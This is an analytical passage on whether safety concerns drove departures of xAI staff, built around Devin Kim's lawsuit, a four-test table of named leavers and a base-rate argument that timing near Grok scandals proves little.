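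Staff at xAI have sometimes gone to the press anonymously instead. The institute mentions a leak in July 2025 about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations so that Grok could learn to recognise human emotions. Staff worried about consent forms that gave the company "perpetual" rights to the recordings. The former employees who told the Washington Post and The Verge that safety was neglected were also anonymous. So many anonymous complaints and so few signed ones suggest that staff thought it was risky to give their names, though people also ask for anonymity for other reasons, such as modesty or not wanting to annoy friends.

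### What Kim said before he sued

Kim's case allows a rare comparison between what a former xAI employee said in public and what he later said in court. A farewell from September 2025 would be the best public statement to use, but press reports about his lawsuit quote nothing he said publicly at the time. The closest substitute is the Center for AI Safety's announcement of 2 June 2026, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026).

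The centre wrote that Kim "joins CAIS from xAI", where he had led work on research infrastructure and post-training tools. It did not mention that xAI had dismissed him almost nine months earlier or that he had complained about its safety practices. In the announcement, Kim said that he had spent his career building powerful AI and that realising its benefits depended on "getting safety right", but he did not criticise xAI.

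Seven days later he sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for his safety warnings. Anyone who had read only the announcement could reasonably have thought he left xAI on good terms for a better job in a field he cared about, which is roughly how most people interpreted Babuschkin's exit.

The comparison is limited because a press office wrote the announcement to celebrate an appointment, Kim's lawyers may have told him to say nothing about xAI before they filed, and he had had months to calm down. But he had a serious grievance, had probably already decided to sue, and had joined an employer that worked on the subject of his complaint. If he could appear in public without hinting at his grievance, readers can infer very little from a silent farewell by someone with more to lose. Similarly, Guodong Zhang's cheerful goodbye left out his reported quarrel with Musk over coding.

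These two cases cannot be used to estimate how often friendly statements hide a conflict, because conflicts that never became public cannot be counted. But they are a reason not to assume that it is rare.

### Four tests for a safety-driven exit

Since the tone of a farewell is a poor guide, it makes sense to look for other evidence:

- **A stated reason.** The person said, at the time or later, that concern about safety at xAI led to the exit. Someone who left to work on safety but had no complaint about xAI meets this only in part.
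- **Earlier objections.** The person objected to how xAI handled safety before leaving. This is the most useful evidence if a dated record exists, because nobody can invent such a record afterwards to make an exit look principled.
- **A job close to safety.** The person was in a position to see safety problems and would have had to answer for them. This makes a safety motive more plausible but cannot establish one, since safety staff also leave for money, rest and better jobs.
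- **A later choice that fits.** The person went on to work on safety, or turned down more lucrative work to avoid contributing to the problem. People who already cared about safety before they joined may do this whatever happened at xAI.

The table applies these tests to the people whose exits come up most often in the argument. A dash means there is no public evidence either way.

| Person | Stated reason | Earlier objections | Job close to safety | Later choice that fits |
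|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | In part: to support safety research, with no criticism of xAI | — (he defended xAI's controls in February 2025) | In part: he oversaw engineering | In part: a firm with a safety aim, then River AI |
| Christian Szegedy | — | — | No | No: chief scientist at Morph Labs |
| Jimmy Ba | No: to "recalibrate" | — (Kim alleges that he opposed safety work) | Yes: head of research and safety | — |
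| Robert Keele | No: family, and "daylight between our worldviews" | — | In part: legal risk | — |
| Norman Mu | — (he wrote proudly of the team's work) | — | Yes: led the AI safety team | — |
| Vincent Stark | — | — | Yes: head of product safety | — |
| Alex Chen | — | — | In part: Grok's personality and behaviour | — |
| Devin Kim | Did not resign; alleges that xAI fired him over safety | Yes, by his account, including a written report | Yes: AI safety team from July 2025 | Yes: president of the Center for AI Safety |

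Kim has the strongest case. Because xAI dismissed him, the tests bear on whether safety was the reason. His objections matter most, especially his written report to the legal department. His later job adds little, because he already cared about safety when he joined xAI and his ally Hendrycks runs the centre that hired him.

Babuschkin partly meets three of the tests and fully meets none. Mu does about as well, but for a different reason. His job was the closest of anyone's to catastrophic-risk safety, though almost nothing else about his exit is public. Evidence that he objected to the release of Grok Code Fast 1 would make him the best example of a safety-driven resignation at xAI, while evidence that he approved it would leave almost no case that he resigned over safety.

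Ba's row shows the risk of relying on job titles. A headline saying that the "head of safety" had left would be accurate but, if Kim is right about Ba, badly misleading.

The dashes are the main result, but a dash does not mean "no". An employee's objections usually stay inside a company unless someone sues or leaks, so the tests can confirm that safety drove an exit much more easily than they can rule it out. Critics therefore cannot treat the exits of Mu, Stark and Chen as protests, and xAI's defenders cannot treat the lack of a protest as evidence that the leavers were satisfied.

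### Why timing proves little

With so little direct evidence, many people infer motives from dates and treat an exit soon after a scandal as a reaction to it. This reasoning fails at xAI because scandals and departures were both so common. Grok's four most serious scandals of 2025 began in late February, on 14 May, on 8 July and in late December. The six weeks after each add up to 168 days, or 46% of a year, so someone who left on a random day would have had nearly an even chance of leaving within six weeks of a scandal, even if it had no influence on them. Babuschkin's exit 36 days after the Hitler posts is therefore not surprising. Wu and Ba left a little more than six weeks after the flood of sexual images began, but an eight-week window that included them would cover about 61% of the year.

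Wayt counted more than 50 departures from the Grok team in the months after SpaceX bought xAI, or about ten a month. At that rate, somebody would have left within days of any event, so a departure soon after a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal caused it.

A better way to use departure dates would be to compare how many people left in the weeks after a scandal with how many left in ordinary weeks, and check whether any rise was larger among safety staff. xAI has not published the figures needed for this, and three safety leaders would be too few for a firm comparison.

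Timing is stronger evidence when the event is rare and specific to the person. Kim says xAI fired him three days after he briefed Musk on his safety project, in the week he was due to demonstrate it to the company's leaders. Few days in his seventeen months at xAI fit that description, so the timing supports his account far more than the five-week gap between a Grok scandal and Babuschkin's departure supports any theory about why Babuschkin left. It is still not conclusive, because xAI was also cutting staff at the time.
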